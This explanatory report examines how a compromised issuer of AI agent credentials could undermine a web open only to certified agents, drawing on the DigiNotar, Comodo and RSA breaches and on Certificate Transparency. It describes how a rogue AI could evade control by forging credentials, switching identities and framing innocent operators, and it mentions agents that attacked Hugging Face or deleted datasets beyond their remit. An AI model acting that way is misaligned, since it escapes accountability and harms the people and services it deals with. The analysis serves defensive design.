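# What would happen if a central issuer of AI agent credentials were compromised

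## Why a web open only to certified AI agents depends on a few issuers

An AI agent is an AI system that can plan a task and carry it out, for example by comparing products on several websites and buying one. An agent credential is a signed statement about an agent, such as who operates it or what it may do. The issuer is the body that signs credentials, and the verifier is the service that checks a credential and decides whether to admit its holder. In a gated agent web, services would admit an AI agent only if it presented a credential from a recognised issuer. Nobody has built such a web in full, but websites, banks and payment networks have begun to admit agents on this basis.

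Suppose someone asks an agent to buy shoes with a Visa card. To present itself to shops as approved, the agent must first pass through Visa's enrolment programme, where, according to VentureBeat, Visa vets it and gives it its own signing key. The agent then visits a shop's website and attaches a digital signature to its request. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a guide for merchants and developers, describes validating that signature as the shop's primary task.

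The shop can hand the task to Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen) describes the steps. Cloudflare's software reads an identifier for the agent's key in the request and fetches the matching public key from a directory that Visa hosts. It confirms that the request has not expired (the example in the post is valid for one hour), that its one-time value has not appeared before, and that a tag marks the agent as either browsing or paying. Then it verifies the signature. If every check passes, the shop can let the agent in.

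The shop now knows that the holder of a particular key sent the request, and that Visa lists the key. It has not examined the agent, and accepts it because it trusts Visa. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use a valid agent identity, so the identity does not even show that a language model is at work.

### Keys, certificates and trust stores

A digital signature depends on two numbers, a private key and a public key, that software generates together. The owner signs messages with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone can use the public key to check that the private key's holder signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. Working out the private key from the public key is impractical if the key is long enough and the software chose it unpredictably.

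Visa vouches for an agent by listing its public key. In other designs, the issuer signs a certificate, a small file that links a public key to a name, and the agent presents it with its request. A certificate authority (CA) is an issuer that signs certificates, most often for website domains. A verifier needs the CA's public key to check its signature. *RFC 5280* (Cooper et al., 2008), the internet standard for certificates, explains that verifying software starts with only a limited number of these CA keys.

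A chain of certificates links the agent or website to a root certificate that the verifier already trusts. The end certificate, at the bottom, belongs to the agent or website. An intermediate certificate, above it, lets its holder sign further certificates on behalf of a root. The root certificate, at the top, contains the CA's main public key, and the CA signs it with the matching private key. The verifier checks the signatures upward until it reaches a root in its trust store, the list of root certificates that a browser, operating system or program accepts. No higher authority vouches for the root, so the verifier trusts it because whoever maintains the list included it.

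Every certificate has an expiry date, but the issuer can revoke it earlier, for instance after someone steals the private key. Cooper and colleagues describe a method in which the issuer publishes a signed list of revoked certificates' serial numbers every hour, day or week. A verifier can therefore go on accepting a revoked certificate until the next list appears.

Logins work on the same principle. An identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra, logs a user in and vouches for them to other applications with a login token, a signed message that usually expires soon. The applications check the provider's signature and never see the password. People can already use a Google account to log in to many websites that Google does not own. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that tying agents to legal identities could be a natural extension of this practice.

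Attestation applies the idea to machines, using a signed report, rooted in a hardware key, of what software a machine is running. *RFC 9334*, published by the internet standards body IETF, gives the example of a bank's system that might refuse to transact with another system unless it knows the other is in a good state. The hardware manufacturer then acts as an issuer, because the bank has to take the manufacturer's word that the key sits inside a genuine chip.

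All of these arrangements save the verifier work. A shop cannot investigate thousands of agents, but it can keep a short list of issuers. An issuer also becomes more useful as more services recognise it, since agent IDs, as Chan and colleagues note, are useful only where other parties can recognise them. According to Cooper and colleagues, a long list of trusted CAs is hard to maintain, while a single CA could confine users to a closed community. The likely outcome is a modest number of issuers, each able to get an agent admitted by any verifier that lists the issuer's key.

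### Why anyone would gate the web against rogue AI

A rogue AI is one acting outside the control of those responsible for it. Evaluators already test for some of the abilities it would need. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute treats self-replication as a precursor to AI systems evading human control. An AI that had copied itself onto machines of its own choosing would still need computing power, money and accounts, much of which it would have to get from businesses that could refuse to deal with it.

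Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want ID requirements for agents to become stricter as the stakes rise. An agent might have to supply extra information before opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. They also want investigators to be able to trace agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026 eventually turned out to be OpenAI's. But an AI with no human operator, running on poorly monitored machines, could leave its victims with nobody to hold responsible.

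Tracing an agent also makes it possible to stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists intervening when a system malfunctions or causes harm as one purpose of agent credentials. Chan and colleagues describe a blunter method, in which a service gives agents and humans separate entrances and closes only the agents' entrance during a self-spreading attack.

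Requiring credentials would hinder a rogue AI but not confine it. Hadfield and colleagues expect that a rogue AI shut out of ordinary finance might turn to cryptocurrencies, which lack an identity layer. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity from the US standards agency, warns that services may struggle to tell an agent from a human when users share their passwords with their agents. The requirement would also make a valid credential very valuable to a rogue AI or anyone helping one.

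### Stolen credentials, misbehaving agents and compromised issuers

Three different breakdowns can put a harmful agent on the inside with a valid credential, and people often run them together.

One kind of compromise is the theft of a single agent's credential. Many agents still carry plain tokens or access keys that work for whoever holds them, and NIST reports that these often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys. The thief gains one agent's identity and permissions. In *SAGA* (2025), a proposed security architecture for agents, an agent that receives another's keys can contact the same parties and use the same access tokens, but only until a token expires or reaches its request limit, or until someone deactivates the original agent. An agent that copies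 itself gains no more, because the copy has the same identity and keys as its parent. The remedy is to revoke one credential. Short lifetimes reduce the damage further, as do tokens that work only for a holder who can prove possession of a separate private key.

An agent can also do harm even if its issuer certified it honestly and nobody stole anything. Otsuka and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a language model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee its behavior. In NIST's example, an agent with overly broad access may delete entire datasets or codebases while pursuing a legitimate goal. The credential still serves its purpose, because it identifies an operator who can answer to the injured party. A fault in a widely used model could make thousands of certified agents misbehave together, but the issuer would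 know about those agents and could revoke their credentials.

Issuer compromise is any event that lets an outsider obtain valid signatures from an issuer, and it removes that ceiling. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents that work across organisations, requires a verifier to check that a recognised certificate authority (CA) signed the agent's certificate, that the signature is valid, that the identifier in the certificate matches the key behind the request, that the CA belongs to the organisation named in the certificate, that the certificate is within its dates, and that nobody has revoked the agent's identifier. An attacker who can obtain the CA's signature can invent an agent, generate a key pair for it, fill in suitable dates and have the certificate signed. Every check then passes, including the revocation check, because nobody has revoked an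 agent they don't know about. The attacker can repeat this as many times as it likes with almost no effort.

The rule in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* that a CA may certify only its own organisation's agents would restrict which names the attacker could use, but not how many agents they could invent under those names. The usual defence against a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many, is the issuer itself. *SAGA* prevents such attacks by making each agent register with a central provider, which works only while the provider registers agents honestly. *AgentDID* (2026), a scheme for agents to authenticate one another, assumes that the issuer issues credentials correctly, so it does not address issuer compromise. Such assumptions are normal in protocol design, but a security proof that relies on one does not cover what happens when the issuer fails.

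A rogue AI would gain much more from a compromised issuer than from one stolen credential. With a stolen credential, it would lose access as soon as someone noticed. With a compromised issuer, it could switch to a new identity after each misdeed, or sign certificates in the names of innocent operators so that investigators would suspect them instead. Cooper and colleagues draw the same contrast for certificates in general, writing that a user who fails to protect a private key lets an attacker masquerade as that user, while the theft of a certificate authority's signing key may have a "catastrophic effect".

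### Four ways to compromise an issuer

In the NIST bulletin *Preparing for and Responding to Certification Authority Compromise and Fraudulent Certificate Issuance*, Turner, Polk and Barker (2012) sorted attacks on CAs by point of entry. An attacker can deceive the registration authority, which checks applicants; take over the registration authority; take over the CA's issuing system without obtaining its key; or obtain the key. A slightly different division works better for asking how long a compromise lasts and who can end it: a stolen key, a weak key, a deceived or misused issuing process, and capture.

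An attacker who steals the issuer's private key can sign credentials on their own computer. The issuer has no record of these signatures, so it cannot list the credentials it needs to revoke. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues advise certificate authorities (CAs) to keep keys in tamper-resistant hardware and divide duties among staff. After a compromise, Turner and colleagues call for revoking the CA's own certificate and replacing every certificate it has issued, and if the CA is a root, every verifier has to remove it from its trust store.

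A weak key gives an attacker the same power without a break-in. If the software that generated the key chose its random numbers badly, an outsider may be able to calculate the private key from the public one. Turner and colleagues thought this much less likely than theft if the CA had generated its key properly, but they told CAs to plan for it because software defects had produced poor random numbers before. The issuer's alarms and access logs can't detect the calculation because it doesn't involve the issuer's systems. Several attackers can each do it independently, and the key has been weak since the issuer made it.

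An attacker who deceives or misuses the issuing process can get the issuer to sign something it should not, without stealing its key. In the bulletin's simplest example, Eve persuades a CA that she is Alice and receives a certificate with Alice's name and Eve's public key. An employee's serious error can have the same effect. Intruders can also operate the issuing system themselves, as they did in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA. The damage depends on how much access the attacker gains. After a simple deception, the issuer can find the false certificates, revoke them and warn the people they name. An intruder inside the issuing system may be able to alter the logs and sign false revocation lists that omit the fraudulent certificates, so Turner and colleagues prescribe the same drastic response as for a stolen key.

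Capture is lasting control of an issuer's decisions while it appears to work normally. The NIST bulletin has no class for it, because its remedies are meant for a CA that wants to recover. Chan and colleagues warn that those who certify agents could be "incompetent, captured, or fail to perform any useful certification". Their example is TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices and often skipped the checks it claimed to make. They cite evidence that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites. TRUSTe was a case of neglect rather than capture, but it shows that a certifier's seal can stay in circulation after the checking has stopped.

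A government, criminal group, insider or AI that captured an issuer could approve bad applicants, reject good ones and ignore complaints. The signatures would still be genuine and the log entries in order. Revocation would be of little use, since the issuer decides what to revoke. The remaining remedy is distrust, which means that verifiers stop accepting anything from that issuer. In a gated agent web, this would lock out every honest agent holding the issuer's credentials until another issuer could certify it.

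A compromise of one of these issuers raises the questions of what would fail, how fast the failure would spread, and whether anyone could repair it without also closing the web to honest agents. Agents take irreversible actions at machine speed, as Otsuka and colleagues observe, while a verifier that depends on weekly lists can take up to a week to learn of a revocation. Nobody has publicly reported an AI taking control of a major issuer of agent credentials, so part of any answer has to be inference. The firmer part comes from the well-documented failures of the CAs that certify websites. Chan and colleagues warn that the weaknesses of these CAs carry over to any agent ID that depends on CAs.

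## 2011: the DigiNotar break-in and its forged certificates

In 2011 intruders obtained forged website certificates from two certificate authorities (CAs), Comodo in March and DigiNotar in July. Browser makers continued to trust Comodo but permanently removed DigiNotar from their trust stores. Comodo's much larger size helped it, but unlike DigiNotar, it could also identify which certificates the intruder had obtained.

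### Comodo, March 2011

Comodo let resellers check applicants and order certificates for them. On 15 March an attacker broke into one reseller's account, created a new username and password, and ordered nine certificates. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) lists the seven names they were issued for, including Google's mail service, the Yahoo and Skype login pages, and the Mozilla site where Firefox users download extensions. Comodo's systems signed the certificates because the orders came from an approved account. The attacker never reached the signing keys. According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), an internal check found the fraud almost immediately, and Comodo revoked all nine certificates.

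To use a forged certificate, an attacker must also divert the victim's traffic, so that someone who types in Gmail's address reaches a machine the attacker controls. In this man-in-the-middle attack, the browser accepts the machine's forged certificate and the attacker can read whatever passes through. Comodo reasoned that only someone who controlled the internet's address system could carry out such an attack. Since the certificate orders came mainly from Iran and the targets were communication services, not banks, it concluded that a state was probably responsible. The digital-rights group EFF called the evidence of Iranian involvement strong but circumstantial, because outsiders could have worked through hijacked machines in Iran.

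Revoking the certificates did not fully protect users, because most browsers in 2011 still accepted a certificate if the CA did not respond when asked whether it was valid. Jacob Appelbaum noted in the Tor Project's *Detecting Certificate Authority compromises and web browser collusion* (2011) that an attacker who can divert traffic can also block this check. Google and Mozilla therefore wrote the certificates' serial numbers into browser updates. Appelbaum discovered the incident by spotting those numbers in Chrome's public source code and matching them to the revocation lists that CAs publish. Mozilla had kept quiet until its update was ready because it feared that attackers would block the update, and it later called this the wrong decision.

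EFF counted 85,440 certificates that Comodo's root had signed directly, plus 50 subordinate CAs responsible for another 120,000 domains, and called the root "too big to fail". If the attacker had stolen the root's private key, browser makers would have had to choose between cutting off many of those sites and leaving everyone exposed. Mozilla asked Comodo to stop signing directly from its roots and to use a separate intermediate certificate for each reseller, so that browsers could block one without affecting the rest. Comodo later said on Mozilla's bug tracker that it had last signed a website certificate directly from a root on 8 April.

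Comodo could revoke only the forgeries it knew about. *SSL CA compromise in the wild* (Appelbaum, 2011) quotes Peter Gutmann's warning that any number of others might exist. Nobody found any at Comodo. Four months later, at DigiNotar, a forged certificate that the company didn't know about exposed people at about 300,000 internet addresses.

### Inside DigiNotar's network

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. By 2011 it sold certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and Dutch government services. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in and published two reports. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) is the interim report of 5 September 2011 by the firm's chief executive. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) presents the findings at length.

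The intruder, who may have been one person or several, took over two of DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June. Prins found that the software on these servers was out of date. The machines that signed certificates were on a secure network with no direct connection to the internet, but the firewall between the company's networks had many exceptions. The intruder used the web servers as a relay, moved into the office network during the second half of June, and reached the secure network on 1 July.

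DigiNotar had physically protected its signing machines well. Staff had to pass several electronic doors, a hand scanner and a PIN pad to reach them. But all the CA servers belonged to a single Windows domain, so one administrator's username and weak password gave access to all of them over the network. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder had compromised all eight servers.

The private keys were in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs on request without revealing the key. An employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a PIN to activate a key. After that, the module would sign whatever the CA software sent it, so the intruder could use the keys without stealing them. Some keys were always active because the software needed them to automatically sign revocation lists, which identify cancelled certificates. This meant those keys were also available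 for signing new certificates.

The intruder first tried to sign certificates on 2 July and succeeded on 10 July. According to the logs that Fox-IT recovered, the intruder forged 283 certificates that day, 124 on 18 July and another 124 on 20 July, for a total of 531. Of these, 344 named websites, including those of Google, Facebook, the CIA and Microsoft's update service. The other 187 carried names such as "VeriSign Root CA", as if they belonged to other certificate authorities. The break-in would have been far worse if these had worked as intermediate certificates, which can sign other certificates, but none of the 333 forged certificates that Fox-IT recovered could do so.

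DigiNotar had an automated daily check that compared its certificates with its office records, but the check had broken down. When it was working again on 19 July, it revealed the first forgeries. Staff revoked 128 certificates at once, but the intruder was still signing new ones the next day. Staff revoked another 129 on 21 July and 75 more on 27 July. An outside security firm examined the network, and by the end of the month DigiNotar believed it had contained the intrusion. It did not tell the public or the browser makers.

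### The attack on people in Iran

DigiNotar had missed a certificate valid for any address ending in google.com, and large-scale use of it began on 4 August. Fox-IT could measure the attack because many victims' browsers checked with DigiNotar's own server whether the certificate was still good. By the evening of 29 August, the server had returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and most of the others that Fox-IT sampled came from relays that disguise a user's location.

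The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share one address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never sent requests to DigiNotar. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought that the attacker had most likely diverted the traffic by feeding false answers to the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses. These servers store an answer for a limited time and then request it again, which would explain why the requests to DigiNotar rose in peaks and then suddenly fell. With this method, the attacker would not have needed to control the address system, which Comodo had supposed in March was necessary.

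Anyone who logged in to Gmail through the false site could have exposed their password, stored emails and login cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in. With access to someone's email, the attacker could have reset that person's passwords on Facebook or Twitter. Revoking the certificate would not undo any of this, so Prins advised all users in Iran to log out and back in and, preferably, to change their passwords. Fox-IT did not have the Google data that could have shown how often the attacker used stolen logins.

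The evidence points to Iran but does not establish who ran the whole operation. The intruder once connected to DigiNotar for a few seconds without the usual relay, exposing an Iranian address. A script on one of the CA servers contained a Persian phrase that had also appeared in the Comodo attack. Someone using the name "ComodoHacker" claimed responsibility and described the attack as revenge for the Dutch failure to prevent the Srebrenica massacre of 1995, according to De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)*. The claim had some support, because this person published a program signed with the forged Google certificate, which required its private key. But breaking into a CA and diverting traffic across 143 networks are separate tasks, and different people may have done them.

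### How Chrome exposed the forged certificate

On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google support forum about a warning in the Chrome browser, which had refused to open a page. The page's certificate was sound by the normal rules. It had a genuine signature from a CA in the trust store, it was within its validity dates, and DigiNotar's server reported it as good.

Chrome applied a further test to Google's own sites, which the Google engineer Adam Langley had described in May in ImperialViolet's *Public key pinning* (2011). From version 13, Chrome had a built-in list of keys from Verisign, Equifax, GeoTrust and Google's own CA that Google expected to find in the certificate chains of most of its sites. If none of these keys appeared in the chain, Chrome blocked the page. DigiNotar's key was not on the list. According to Palmer's *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*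 (2011), Chrome did not let users click past the warning, so the attacker could stop them from reaching Google but could not impersonate the site.

Similar reports followed. Germany's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening. By then the attack had run for more than three weeks. It was discovered only because a victim used Chrome, visited one of the few companies on Chrome's list and reported the warning. Chrome would not have warned users about the forged certificates for Yahoo, Facebook or the CIA. DigiNotar's server had also received small numbers of queries about other certificates that Fox-IT could not identify. These queries may have come from smaller attacks or from the intruder's own tests.

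Built-in lists could not easily protect the rest of the web. In the same discussion, *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, Langley (2011) called them "a crappy, dangerous solution" that was possible only because Chrome could send out corrections very quickly. A website that changed its CA before browsers updated their lists would lock out its visitors.

### Why nobody could list all the forgeries

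DigiNotar missed the Google certificate in its clean-up because the certificate's serial number was missing from the CA system's records. Fox-IT eventually found the number in a database file that someone had deleted from the server. The logging software ran on the same machines that the intruder controlled, with full administrative rights, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. Although a suspicious entry was some evidence of forgery, investigators therefore could not treat a clean log as evidence that none had occurred. The intruder could, for instance, have backed up the records, signed several certificates and then restored the backup.

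The surviving records did not match each other either. For 198 of the 531 known forgeries, investigators had a log entry but neither the certificate nor the serial number needed to revoke it. They also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Some probably belonged to the 198, but software errors or abandoned orders could have produced others. Fox-IT described its list of 531 as incomplete.

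DigiNotar's server for validity checks made the gap worse. Following the standard of the time, it normally returned "good" for any serial number that had not been revoked, even one it had no record of. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar began treating every serial number missing from its office records as revoked. This stopped the unknown forgeries in browsers that checked and received a response, but it did not protect people whose software never checked or whose attacker blocked the check.

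The CA software might also have been able to make a second certificate that differed from a genuine one only in its key, with the same serial number and dates. A check by serial number would then approve both. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore decided that nobody could rely even on certificates that seemed to date from before the break-in. They made an exception for a CA that served card payments in shops, because its smartcard had reportedly been in a vault throughout. DigiNotar had no comparable evidence for its other keys.

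Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three grounds for removing the company completely: DigiNotar had kept the break-in from Mozilla for six weeks, nobody knew how many forged certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Some readers objected that this punished thousands of innocent customers. They suggested blocking only the certificates from the months in question, or putting a competent company in charge of the root. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that a new manager could not recall forgeries already in circulation. He thought the dates on the known certificates were probably reliable, but an intruder who had obtained an intermediate certificate could have written any date. Since nobody could rule that out, a partial block would have risked leaving users exposed to forged certificates.

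Mozilla needed more than one update to block DigiNotar's certificates. The first removed DigiNotar's root from Mozilla's trust store. But if another CA had also signed one of DigiNotar's CA certificates, a browser could still trace a DigiNotar-issued certificate to that other CA and accept it. Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) describes a second update, on 6 September, which marked the root and several intermediates as explicitly untrusted.

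If an issuer of agent credentials kept its only records on its signing machines, verifiers would face the same choice. They would need a record that the intruder could not alter. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, later provided such a record for websites.

### The Dutch government and the end of DigiNotar

The Dutch state relied on DigiNotar to secure its citizen login service, its vehicle and property registers, and its communication with lawyers, notaries and taxpayers. The certificates for these services came from a DigiNotar intermediate under the state's own root. The government's computer emergency team judged that the intruder had not compromised these certificates and asked Mozilla not to block them. Mozilla agreed and exempted them in its first update on 30 August.

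The assessment stood for only a few days. On 2 September Fox-IT reported that the intruder had breached the server behind the government certificates. Fox-IT had no proof that any of these certificates had been forged, but it had found two serial numbers on the server that it could not explain. The final report added that someone, presumably the intruder, had switched off that server's logging for eight hours on 2 July. The government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and Mozilla then removed the exception.

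The Dutch government could not stop using the certificates immediately. SANS (2011), a security training organisation, reported that the government had chosen a "controlled transition", in which it took over managing DigiNotar's certificates and watched for abuse while it moved to other suppliers. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* mentions discussions between the Dutch minister Piet Hein Donner and Microsoft about delaying action on the compromised certificates. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns*, the government advised citizens not to log in to websites that still used the certificates.

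Blocking the certificates at once would have cut people off from public services, but accepting them left those people open to the same kind of attack that had just taken place in Iran. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September, but its government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, and most of its other public certificates not until 1 November. The tax administration kept some even longer, after adding other security measures. Two of its systems were so important that Fox-IT could not shut them down to examine them.

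### The theft of SecurID secrets from RSA

An attacker may also break into a central security supplier to reach one of its customers. On 17 March 2011, two days after the attack on Comodo, the American security company RSA announced that intruders had stolen information about its SecurID login tokens. Staff at many companies and government agencies carried these small devices, which typically displayed a new code every minute. To log in, an employee entered the code and a PIN.

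Each token contained a secret number, the seed, and calculated its codes from the seed and the time. The customer's login server held the same seed and did the same calculation, so the seed was a shared secret, unlike the private key behind a digital signature. Anyone who copied the seed could produce the right codes without the token, and RSA kept copies of its customers' seeds. RSA did not say at the time exactly what the intruders had taken, but former employees later told *Wired* that it included the seeds.

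To log in with a stolen seed, an attacker also had to know whose token it belonged to, and that person's username and PIN. RSA said at first that the stolen information would not allow a successful direct attack on its customers but might weaken their protection in a broader one. In early June it confirmed that someone had used the information in an attack on Lockheed Martin, an American defence contractor, which said it had stopped the intruders. RSA then offered to replace tokens for many of its customers, who could not change the seeds in their employees' existing devices.

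## 2012 to 2026: how certificate authorities were made answerable

DigiNotar could not list its forged certificates because it kept its records on machines the intruder controlled. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), by three Google engineers, described a way to keep a second record outside the certificate authorities (CAs). In this system, also called Certificate Transparency (CT), separate operators run public logs of website certificates. An operator can add entries to a log but cannot secretly change or remove old ones. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) traces the system's introduction to the DigiNotar break-in.

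### How a certificate enters a public log

Before a CA signs a website's certificate, it prepares a precertificate with the same names, dates and public key, and sends it to several logs. Each log's software checks that the precertificate leads to a root the log accepts, to keep out junk. It then returns a signed certificate timestamp, a dated promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period, usually a day. The CA copies these timestamps into the final certificate.

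When someone visits the website, the browser checks the logs' signatures on the timestamps as well as the CA's signature on the certificate. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two different logs if the certificate lasts up to 180 days, and from three if it lasts longer. At least two of the logs must have different operators.

Anyone can download the new entries and search them for a domain name. A company that finds a certificate it did not order can ask the CA to revoke it, or ask browser makers to act. If an intruder like DigiNotar's now logged a forged Google certificate, Google could find it. If the intruder did not log it, the certificate would have no timestamps and Chrome would reject it.

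### How a log proves what it contains

The logs would be of little use if an operator could delete an entry unnoticed, so CT arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short number, typically 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same result.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines how a log operator hashes certificates. In a log with eight certificates, d0 to d7, the operator puts a byte with the value 0 in front of each certificate and hashes the result. For d5 this gives H5 = hash(0x00 ‖ d5), where ‖ means joining data end to end. The operator then combines neighbouring hashes in pairs, with a byte of value 1 in front, so that H45 = hash(0x01 ‖ H4 ‖ H5). The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a certificate.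 The operator repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root hash, then signs and publishes it.

```
                    root
               /            \
          H0123              H4567
         /     \            /     \
      H01       H23      H45       H67
     /   \     /   \    /   \     /   \
    H0   H1   H2   H3  H4   H5   H6   H7
```

Someone who has certificate d5 and the signed root hash can check that the log contains d5 without downloading the other seven certificates. The operator supplies an inclusion proof of three hashes: H4, H67 and H0123. The checker then works up the tree:

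1. Hash d5 to get H5.
2. Combine H4 and H5 to get H45.
3. Combine H45 and H67 to get H4567.
4. Combine H0123 and H4567, and compare the result with the signed root hash.

If the two match, d5 is in the log. Any other certificate in that position would have given a different H5, and therefore a different hash at every level above it.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds one level. For n entries, the proof contains at most log2 n hashes, rounded up. Eight entries need 3 hashes, about a million (2^20) need 20, and about a billion (2^30) need 30. At 32 bytes per hash, a proof for a billion certificates takes 960 bytes.

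A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose an auditor saved the root hash when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies H0123, H45 and H67. The auditor combines H0123 with H45 to rebuild the old root hash, then combines H45 with H67 to get H4567, and H0123 with H4567 to rebuild the new root hash. If both match the log's root hashes, the first six certificates are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had removed d2, H0123 would have changed and the old root hash would no longer match. For a log of n entries, the proof contains at most ⌈log2 n⌉ + 1 hashes.

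These proofs have a gap, which Laurie, Messeri and Stradling acknowledge. A dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log and show one to browsers and the other to the people searching for forgeries. Each version would be internally consistent, so only someone who compared the two root hashes would notice. Browsers also accept the signed promise when they connect, without waiting for an inclusion proof. Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement From CT Policy* describes a later check, SCT auditing, which tests whether certificates seen in use are in the logs.

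Honest operators also break the promise to add certificates to their logs by a deadline. Let's Encrypt (2025), a CA that also runs logs, reports that important logs have missed the deadline several times. A newer log design avoids this by removing the delay before certificates are added.

### CT finds a bad certificate only after a CA has signed it

A CA can still sign a certificate for someone who has no right to it. The log will accept that certificate, so somebody has to notice it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina signed twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that translates website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems.

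Fina's certificates went into the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders. By then, one had been valid for more than three months. Cloudflare runs a log and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but its alerts did not work for numerical addresses. It also issues so many certificates of its own that staff could not review them all by hand, and it misrouted the first two reports about Fina's. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack.

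The discovery also depended on luck. Most software that looks up website addresses does not require CT, so Fina's certificates would have worked there without any log entry. Chrome requires CT timestamps for certificates issued after 30 April 2018, according to MDN's reference page *Certificate Transparency*. Firefox began requiring them on desktop computers only in February 2025, as Keeler announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (2025). Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) reports that Firefox for Android followed with version 145. For more than thirteen years after DigiNotar, an attacker with an unlogged certificate could therefore still have deceived Firefox users.

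Google has since tried to close part of this gap by placing a requirement on CAs. DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, told its customers that Chrome's rules would require CAs to log every website certificate, including test certificates, by 15 June 2026. The rule addresses carelessness by CAs, but an intruder would ignore it, so software that does not check for timestamps remains exposed.

### Block lists and shorter lifetimes

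Finding a forged certificate helps only if browsers stop accepting it. Attackers could still block revocation checks, as they could in 2011. The security researcher Helme (2020) called revocation "totally broken" against an attacker who controls the victim's network.

Browser makers have responded by sending lists of revoked certificates to browsers in advance, so that a browser can check its own copy. Google and Mozilla did this by hand for Comodo's nine forged certificates. Firefox now has a general system, CRLite. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025), it has run on desktop computers since version 142 and is faster and more reliable than asking the CA. A browser maker can also block certificates before the CA revokes them, though any block list can contain only certificates that somebody has found. Microsoft blocked Fina's certificates about nine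 hours after Cloudflare's warning, while Fina did not revoke the last of them until the next morning.

If nobody finds a forged certificate, the remaining protection is its expiry date. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum lifetime of website certificates from 398 days to 47. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that revocation services do not protect users adequately at the scale of the internet, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. Twenty-five CAs, including Visa, voted in favour, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Five CAs abstained.

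Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, gives the schedule:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Hicks's *47-Day TLS Certificates* reports that the 200-day limit is in force and that the later steps had not changed by November 2026. CAs will also have to check more often that a customer still controls a domain. Before the reform, they could reuse a check for up to 398 days, but they will eventually have to repeat it after 10 days.

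Shorter lifetimes are a weak defence against a determined attacker. The attack on Gmail users in Iran lasted less than four weeks, so a new 47-day certificate would have outlasted it. Anyone who still controlled the CA's key could also sign another certificate when the first expired. Shorter lifetimes help more with mistakes and with an orderly withdrawal from a CA, because the old certificates expire sooner.

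### Stricter checks before a CA signs

Any CA in a trust store can normally certify any domain, which is why a small Dutch company could certify Google's. A domain owner can now publish a list of the CAs it permits, called a CAA record, in the domain name system. Every CA must check for this record before issuing a certificate. The June 2026 edition of the Forum's rules extended this requirement to records that limit issuance to a particular customer account or method of proving control of the domain.

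Attackers can also defeat the check that an applicant controls a domain. A CA typically asks the applicant to place a random value on the website or in the domain's DNS records, and then looks for it. If the CA looks from only one network location, an attacker who diverts traffic near that location can supply the expected value. Checking from several locations makes this much harder, because the attacker has to divert most of the checks at once.

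Both checks protect a CA against deception by outsiders. They would not have stopped the DigiNotar intruder, who operated the signing systems directly and could have skipped any check the CA's software performed. The checks also depend on that software working properly, and errors in it led to mass revocations at Let's Encrypt in 2020 and DigiCert in 2024.

### Two mass revocations

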